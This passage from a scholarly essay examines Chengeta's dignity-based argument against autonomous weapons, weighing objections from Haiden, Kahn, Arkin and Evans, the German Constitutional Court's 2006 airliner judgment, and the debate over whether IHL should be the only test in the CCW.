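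Basing the argument on reasoning also makes it vulnerable to technical progress. AI systems can now write out moral arguments, and a weapon could be designed to work through one before firing. That would satisfy few opponents of autonomous weapons, so Haiden suggests that their real objection concerns consciousness, the capacity to have experiences. A machine might take great care to protect human life, perhaps more effectively than an exhausted soldier. But it would not feel the weight of killing someone or see him as a being with his own view of the world, and nobody would have to live with the decision.

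This is a better version of Chengeta's third step and is close to what he seems to mean by awareness. It is less certain than "never" suggests, because Haiden says only that machines are not conscious for now. It also doesn't explain why the killer's lack of feeling should wrong the victim.

Haiden tentatively answers with an analogy. If a newspaper sends a critic with no appreciation for music to review a piano concert, it shows the pianist some disrespect, even if the critic works hard and means well. In the same way, using a weapon that cannot appreciate life may express disrespect for the people it kills. Haiden finds this more promising than the claim that such weapons will lead us to see enemies as vermin. That claim is a guess about psychology, and better education and oversight might prevent the effect. But he does not think disrespect is inevitable. The pianist might welcome the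 review for the sake of his career, and what an act expresses depends partly on how people interpret it.

Chengeta notes, while making a different point, that people can commit an outrage on a dead body even though the dead person will never know. This could serve as a reply, because it suggests that some acts are disrespectful whatever the victim thinks of them. People can still disagree about whether killing by machine is one of these acts, and those who do not already find it degrading may not see the resemblance.

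### Mines, shells and commanders

Older weapons also kill without a decision about each victim. A gunner shells a trench without knowing who is in it. An anti-personnel mine is even more like a mousetrap than a robot is, because it kills or maims whoever steps on it. If respect for dignity requires someone to consider each victim, these weapons violate it too. Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons and agrees that they compromise dignity, but she does not think they are unique in this, so she advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

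Chengeta does not compare autonomous weapons with mines, artillery or bombs. He could easily accept that mines violate dignity, since most states have already banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because they harm civilians. Condemning artillery and bombs would be much harder, because few armies could fight without them.

Haiden suggests a way to separate them. In earlier forms of mechanised killing, people always made the decision to kill, even when many shared it. The gunner has judged that this trench is worth attacking at this moment. The people who launch an autonomous weapon cannot foresee what it will do in a complex situation, so it may decide to kill someone no human had in mind. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, add that the wrong lies in the process of targeting rather than its physical effect. A shell does not classify anyone, but they object, in a passage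 Haiden quotes, that an autonomous weapon reduces a person to something "statistically determined, processed, and rendered actionable".

These replies identify a real difference between an autonomous weapon and a shell, but it is less clear that the difference counts in favour of the shell. The men in the trench could also complain that nobody considered them as individuals.

The commander who launches an autonomous weapon poses a similar problem for Chengeta's argument. She may know the area well, weigh the risks and think hard about whether to attack. Haiden thinks this is enough to make her a moral agent, as generals and politicians far from the battlefield already are. Chengeta's best reply would be that the commander has deliberated about an operation, not about a person. Heyns made this argument in 2017, when he wrote that someone must "sign off" on the need for force in the particular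 case.

What the rule forbids depends on what counts as a particular case. If each individual is a separate case, the rule also forbids shelling the trench. If a known group at a known time can count as one case, the rule permits some autonomous weapons, such as one that a commander sends for two minutes against a column of soldiers she is watching. Chengeta would probably want a standard somewhere between these, but his account of dignity gives no way to decide where to set it.

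### When dignity favours the machine

The American philosopher Leonard Kahn grants much of Chengeta's position but rejects a complete ban. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) imagines a university that sends a robot into a derelict building to exterminate disease-carrying vermin. Most people would not object to the robot choosing which animals to kill, but many would object if it chose among human beings. Kahn is willing to assume that using such a machine against soldiers expresses contempt for them.

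Kahn then describes an officer in a just war who needs to capture a position. The only troops available would probably fail to distinguish civilians from fighters, while an advanced autonomous weapon would tell them apart accurately. Kahn argues that the officer may use the weapon, and must use it if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on civilians' dignity. In a third version, well-behaved troops are also available, but the weapon is more accurate than they are. Kahn thinks dignity then requires using the weapon, unless there is some other reason against it.

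The argument relies on a distinction between basic and non-basic dignity, with basic dignity taking priority. Failing to protect civilians violates their basic dignity, because injury and death damage or destroy their ability to direct their own lives. Contempt for a soldier violates only his non-basic dignity, because the attitude itself takes nothing further from him. Kahn's position illustrates Perišić's (2025) observation that people who oppose a total ban do not necessarily think these weapons respect dignity.

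Chengeta could respond that dignity is absolute, as it is in the German constitutional law he cites, so nobody may violate one person's dignity to protect another's. He did not develop this reply, and it would need a principle that distinguishes violating dignity from failing to prevent a violation. Calling dignity a mother right ranks it above other rights, but an officer would still not know what to do when the dignity of two groups conflicts.

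A more promising reply challenges Kahn's ranking. If Chengeta is right about the mousetrap, a machine that decides whether a person lives treats him as a thing, which looks like a serious violation in its own right rather than an insult added to an ordinary killing. Kahn admits that his distinction between the two levels is rough, and he does not explain in detail why such treatment belongs on the lower one.

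### Arkin's question about supervision

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who opposes a ban, questions whether weapons with a human "in the loop" can be separated from weapons without one. He asks at what level the human is in the loop. He points out that some military systems already operate with very little supervision, including the Phalanx gun on warships and a South Korean robot platform.

Chengeta answers that being able to supervise a machine is not the same as making its decision. He argues that people worry about the creation of machines that can decide to kill and carry out the decision with no human contribution, even if an operator could in principle supervise them. He also predicts that supervision may "dwindle to nothing" once armies deploy the weapons.

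The distinction is sound. An operator who watches a screen while a machine attacks dozens of targets a minute has not decided to attack any of them. Phalanx is also a weak example for Arkin to use against an argument from dignity, since its main task is to shoot down incoming missiles. But Chengeta has not answered the question about levels. Suppose that the machine shows the operator one person, displays the grounds for selecting him and waits 30 seconds for a veto. If she studies the picture and lets the attack proceed, we can reasonably say that she has decided to kill him. In his answer to Arkin, Chengeta seems to condemn this weapon because it *could* have acted alone, but in the conclusion of his article he condemns only weapons without meaningful human control.

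## Dignity against arguments from legal compliance and lives saved

Arkin's main objection to a ban is that it could lead to more civilian deaths. In a passage Chengeta quotes, Arkin argues that human soldiers keep committing atrocities and making mistakes, and that banning autonomous weapons neglects a moral duty to prevent some of these with better technology. He considers a ban premature at the very least. In a compliance argument like this one, whether autonomous weapons are acceptable depends on how well they would follow IHL and how many lives they would save or take.

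### Performance as an argument for and against

The strongest case for autonomous weapons starts from how soldiers behave. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may fire on a family car that fails to stop, because waiting could get him killed. An army can risk losing a machine, so it can program the machine to wait until someone shoots. Soldiers who have just lost friends sometimes take revenge on villagers, but a machine feels no grief or anger. If machines did make fewer mistakes and commit no atrocities, a ban would result in some civilian deaths that an army could have avoided.

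Chengeta cites the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman for the view that the law gives no basis for a ban, and that a ban might do harm by giving up the weapons' possible advantages. Their 2013 paper is subtitled "Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can". *Friend of Humans* (2015) cites it alongside an article from the same year in which Marco Sassòli discusses the weapons' potential advantages for respect of international humanitarian law.

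Evans examined whether the Martens Clause could support a ban and called the clause a "tenuous but discernible threat" to the weapons. Lawyers could condemn a weapon under distinction or proportionality only after analysing how armies use it and what it does, but a broad reading of "the public conscience" could outlaw it before it exists. Evans saw this as a danger for states that want the weapons and suggested how they might protect their interests.

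Many opponents use the same test as Arkin but expect a different result. Mutuma (2022), in *Impact of Contemporary Weapons and Technology on International Humanitarian Law*, worries that machines without a combatant's emotions may fail to distinguish civilians from combatants or to observe other principles of humanitarian law. Arkin agrees that machines lack emotions but expects this to prevent massacres. Either could be right about a particular weapon in a particular place, and testing could help show which.

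IHL is a set of rules and does not simply aim to minimise deaths. A commander may not bomb a school on purpose, even if the shock would end the war and save thousands of lives. The proportionality rule applies to each attack separately, regardless of whether another army would have killed more people. A weapon could therefore satisfy the rules and still kill more civilians than human soldiers would, or save lives overall while breaking a rule. But the legal argument and the argument from lives saved both depend on how the weapon performs, so better engineering or failures in the field can reverse a verdict on it.

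### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that human crews carry out 100 strikes and wrongly kill 10 civilians, whom they mistake for fighters, while machines wrongly kill 4 in 100 similar strikes. Anyone who counts lives will prefer the machines, because six fewer civilians die. IHL also favours the machines, since precaution includes choosing, where feasible, the means of attack that endangers civilians least. If the machines instead wrongly killed 14 civilians, four more than the crews, both reasons would favour the crews.

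Chengeta would reject the machines in both cases. Suppose each set of strikes also lawfully kills 200 enemy fighters. The compliance argument concerns the 4 or 14 civilians. On Chengeta's view, using the machines also wrongs the 200 fighters, because no human being decided that they should die. This would be true even if the machines never hit a civilian.

His view becomes hard to hold if the gap is large enough. If the crews would kill 500 civilians and the machines 4, rejecting the machines means that 496 more civilians die. The 200 fighters die either way, and they gain only a human decision to kill them. The 496 civilians have dignity too, and they might reasonably ask why the way the fighters die matters more than whether they themselves live.

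Chengeta could question whether an army has to choose between the two. It could let a machine identify targets and leave the decision to a person. If 6 civilians died under that arrangement, requiring a human decision would lead to two additional deaths instead of 496. The army could also call off strikes that its crews cannot carry out with reasonable care. These are good answers to most versions of the example, but they are weaker where the enemy jams the radio link or the fighting moves too fast for anyone to judge, because a human decision may then be impossible or may remove most of the benefit.

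Chengeta gives no number of lives saved that would outweigh dignity. He writes that dignity takes precedence when it conflicts with other rights, and he treats even the right to life as one that dignity can limit. In their 2026 article, Chengeta and Manyatera recommend a treaty against autonomous weapons that are not under meaningful human control, with no exception for weapons that save lives. Chengeta opens the 2016 article more cautiously, saying that the weapons "clearly promise a potential to save lives" and that it is difficult to call their use ethical or unethical before they are available. He drops this caution by the conclusion, though he has not argued that the weapons would save few lives.

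He could add an exception for catastrophes. This would make the view easier to accept, but he would have to say where the limit lies, and governments would have an incentive to claim that they had reached it.

### The hijacked airliners

Chengeta's main legal support for putting dignity first is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. A 2005 German law allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop the attack. Only the defence minister or a deputy could give the order. The law followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a 2003 incident in which an armed man threatened to crash a light aircraft into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. Six people challenged the law, arguing that it let the state kill the victims of a crime, and the court declared it void.

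The court reasoned that passengers on a hijacked airliner are helpless. If the state shoots the plane down to protect people on the ground, it treats the passengers as objects, because it kills them "as a means to save others". This is so even if they will probably die soon anyway, since dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live. The court called the idea that passengers accept this risk by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". It also pointed out that a minister would have to decide within minutes on uncertain information. The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

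The court's judgment supports Chengeta against the view that saving enough lives can justify a violation of dignity. Under its reasoning, the state could not shoot down an airliner with 100 passengers even if it were heading for a stadium of 50,000 people. The judgment also supplies a principle that Chengeta needed in reply to Kahn. The state must not violate dignity itself, and its duty to stop others from doing so requires it to use only permitted means.

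The judgment does not show that a machine's decision to kill violates dignity. The passengers were innocent, while IHL allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants. Lepsius, whose commentary Chengeta cites, sums up the ruling as a prohibition on deliberately causing the death of innocent people. The Federal Constitutional Court described the forbidden measures as deployments "outside of a state of war". The decision also belonged to a minister rather than a machine, and the shooting would have violated the passengers' dignity even if the minister had thought hard before ordering it. The wrong lay in using innocent people as a means, so the case does not settle whether human deliberation is necessary.

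The court also considered an aircraft carrying only attackers, a part of the judgment that Chengeta does not mention. It found that shooting down such an aircraft is compatible with human dignity. The attackers have dignity too, but the state does not turn them into objects by defending others against them. It holds them responsible for what they have chosen to do, and they can save themselves by turning away or landing. (The law fell in this respect as well, but only because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.)

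An enemy pilot on a bombing run is much more like these attackers than like the passengers. A conscript asleep in his barracks is a harder case, because he is attacking nobody and cannot save himself by changing course. Chengeta could argue that the court allowed force because the attackers were personally responsible for an attack, and that this reason does not cover the conscript. But IHL lets human soldiers kill him too, so this argument would rule out much ordinary warfare as well as autonomous weapons.

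The court's general test is more useful to Chengeta than the outcome of the case. Under the test, public authorities may not treat a person in a way that calls into question that person's status "as a conscious subject". A weapon that matches people against a stored profile might do that, but to show this Chengeta would need the argument about machines and moral awareness that he already makes without the judgment. The test also comes from German constitutional law, which gives dignity a rank that other countries need not give it.

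Chengeta cites the German judgment to support the precedence of dignity, but the court did not settle whether that precedence has a limit. It declined to decide whether people might have to sacrifice their lives if that were the only way to stop an attack aimed at destroying the state and its legal order.

### Whether an inhuman weapon can be humane

Evans sums up the compliance argument by suggesting that a "literally inhuman" weapon might be more humane than soldiers. Chengeta replies that "the game is over", but this ignores his own distinction, a few pages earlier, between "humanity" as humankind and "humanity" as the quality of being humane. He also quotes the Red Cross surgeon Robin Coupland's observation that being human does not guarantee humane behaviour. Chengeta therefore needs an argument for why something that is not a person cannot be humane.

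Chengeta could have answered Evans with a definition he quotes from the Red Cross jurist Jean Pictet, who described humanity as "a sentiment of active goodwill towards mankind" that includes pity and mercy. A machine has no sentiments, so it can never be humane in Pictet's sense, however many people it spares. Evans, though, seems to mean that a weapon is humane if it causes less suffering. People ordinarily use the word this way too, as when they call a method of slaughter humane because the animal suffers less, whatever the slaughterman feels.

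Who is right depends on which sense the law requires. A guard who treats prisoners well only because he fears an inspection has still met his duty to treat them humanely, which favours Evans. Chengeta could answer that the Martens Clause, with its "principles of humanity", requires more than correct conduct, but he would have to defend that reading, which is arguable.

Chengeta also thinks Evans wants to exclude the Martens Clause to strengthen the power of states, and he quotes the German jurist Carl Schmitt's warning that "whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat". The suspicion has some basis, given Evans's advice to states that want the weapons. But Evans's purpose doesn't affect whether machines would cause less suffering, and Schmitt's warning also applies to Chengeta, who invokes humanity throughout his article.

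### Chengeta's own arguments from IHL

Chengeta also argues from legal compliance. In the same year as the dignity article, he published a separate assessment, *Measuring autonomous weapon systems against international humanitarian law* (Chengeta, 2016). Chengeta and Manyatera cite it to support their statement that the weapons lack human judgment and so raise serious questions about compliance with IHL. They also adopt the ICRC's warning that users will not know what the weapon will strike.

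Chengeta can consistently object to autonomous weapons on grounds of both human judgment and dignity, just as a soldier might refuse an order because it is both illegal and degrading. If machines became better than soldiers at recognising civilians, that would greatly weaken the objection from human judgment without affecting the objection from dignity. Relying on both objections is also risky, because campaigners who stress that machines cannot tell a farmer from a fighter may lead their audience to conclude that a machine that could would be acceptable.

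Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Chengeta (2017), in *Are Autonomous Weapon Systems the Subject of Article 36*, examined how this duty applies to autonomous weapons. Chengeta (2022) questioned whether such reviews are of much use if existing law is inadequate for these weapons: "That which is inadequate cannot be an effective yardstick." By then he was asking both whether the weapons would comply with international humanitarian law and whether that law was the right test.

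### Whether IHL should be the only test

Chengeta and Manyatera develop this doubt in their article of May 2026, but much of the text is older. They call a UN meeting of December 2021 "recent" and give November 2021 as the date they consulted their internet sources. Their account of what governments want is therefore about five years old, although their argument does not depend on the date.

They start from three rules that decide whether a weapon is unlawful in itself: it must not be indiscriminate by nature, cause superfluous injury, or do serious damage to the environment. They accept these rules but deny that the rules are enough. Twelve European states negotiated the first Geneva Convention in 1864, and twenty years later the imperial powers met in Berlin to divide up Africa. Most Africans still lived under colonial rule when states adopted the Geneva Conventions of 1949. They conclude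 that nobody should assume that IHL contains everything formerly colonised peoples would have wanted in it.

Some of this history is careless. The article says that all African countries were under colonial rule in 1949, but Egypt and Ethiopia were already independent, and a footnote calls African participation in that year's conference "limited", which implies there was some. A bigger problem is that the law changed after decolonisation. Chengeta wrote in 2016 that wars of self-determination helped bring about the Additional Protocols of 1977 and the CCW of 1980. The duty to review new weapons comes from one of those protocols, so the 1864 negotiations cannot explain everything that is missing from it.

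Chengeta and Manyatera have a better argument that does not depend on who was present. They admit that African customs contain many of the same rules as IHL, but object that IHL covers only how people fight, not who attacks whom or why. They use the term "African freedom ethics" for values concerning freedom from violence, domination and discrimination. Their evidence includes Thabo Mbeki's 1996 speech "I am an African", the African Union's goal of "silencing the guns", and the African Charter's statement that nothing justifies the domination of one people by another. They find these values mainly in two bodies of law other than IHL.

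The law on resorting to war forbids states to attack each other except in narrow circumstances such as self-defence. A government that risks no soldiers may go to war more readily. The authors propose that a weapon should be unlawful in itself if it poses a real risk to peace, even if it could comply with IHL. This would be a large change and could also cover armed drones and long-range missiles. The same weapon might also help a weak state resist an invasion.

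Lawyers have good reason to keep the two bodies of law apart. The authors explain that under the older doctrine of just war, those who fought without a just cause were criminals without rights. Separate rules for the conduct of war protect soldiers and civilians on both sides, whoever started the war. The proposal does not threaten this protection, because a ban on a weapon would bind both sides equally.

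Human rights law contains detailed rules against discrimination that international humanitarian law lacks. If a weapon's software misidentified black people more often than white people, the authors think this should be a ground for prohibiting the weapon.

These additions mostly extend the compliance argument to more law. Whether a weapon makes war more likely or discriminates by race is an empirical question, and engineers could correct a biased system. But human rights law also includes the right to dignity, so if that law is relevant, governments have to answer Chengeta's older argument that a machine's decision to kill violates dignity however well the machine performs.

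### The case for keeping the CCW to IHL

Several governments resisted this at the December 2021 meeting. Israel's delegation said the CCW is "an IHL-focused framework" and supported deleting the phrase "international human rights law" from the draft report. India's delegation said it could not accept the phrase anywhere in the text. Their position has a sound basis in the treaty. Chengeta and Manyatera themselves explain that the CCW applies to armed conflict and that its purpose is to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. States that joined it on those terms can fairly object if others use it to make rules for policing.

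Other states gave practical reasons. Canada valued the CCW because its members include the major military powers, and a treaty made without them might not bind the countries that build the weapons. Britain argued that IHL and the existing rules on developing, buying and using weapons could regulate the new technology well enough. The ICRC disagreed, even though it specialises in IHL, and said existing rules "do not hold all the answers".

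The argument from the treaty's mandate shows what the CCW may properly discuss, but not that a weapon is acceptable once it complies with IHL. Chengeta and Manyatera therefore want states to negotiate under the UN General Assembly, giving equal weight to the law on resorting to war, IHL and human rights law. That would meet Israel's objection but not Canada's. They point to African states' role in recent disarmament treaties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined one of their examples, the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In November 2026, governments chose to keep working on autonomous weapons within the CCW and under IHL.
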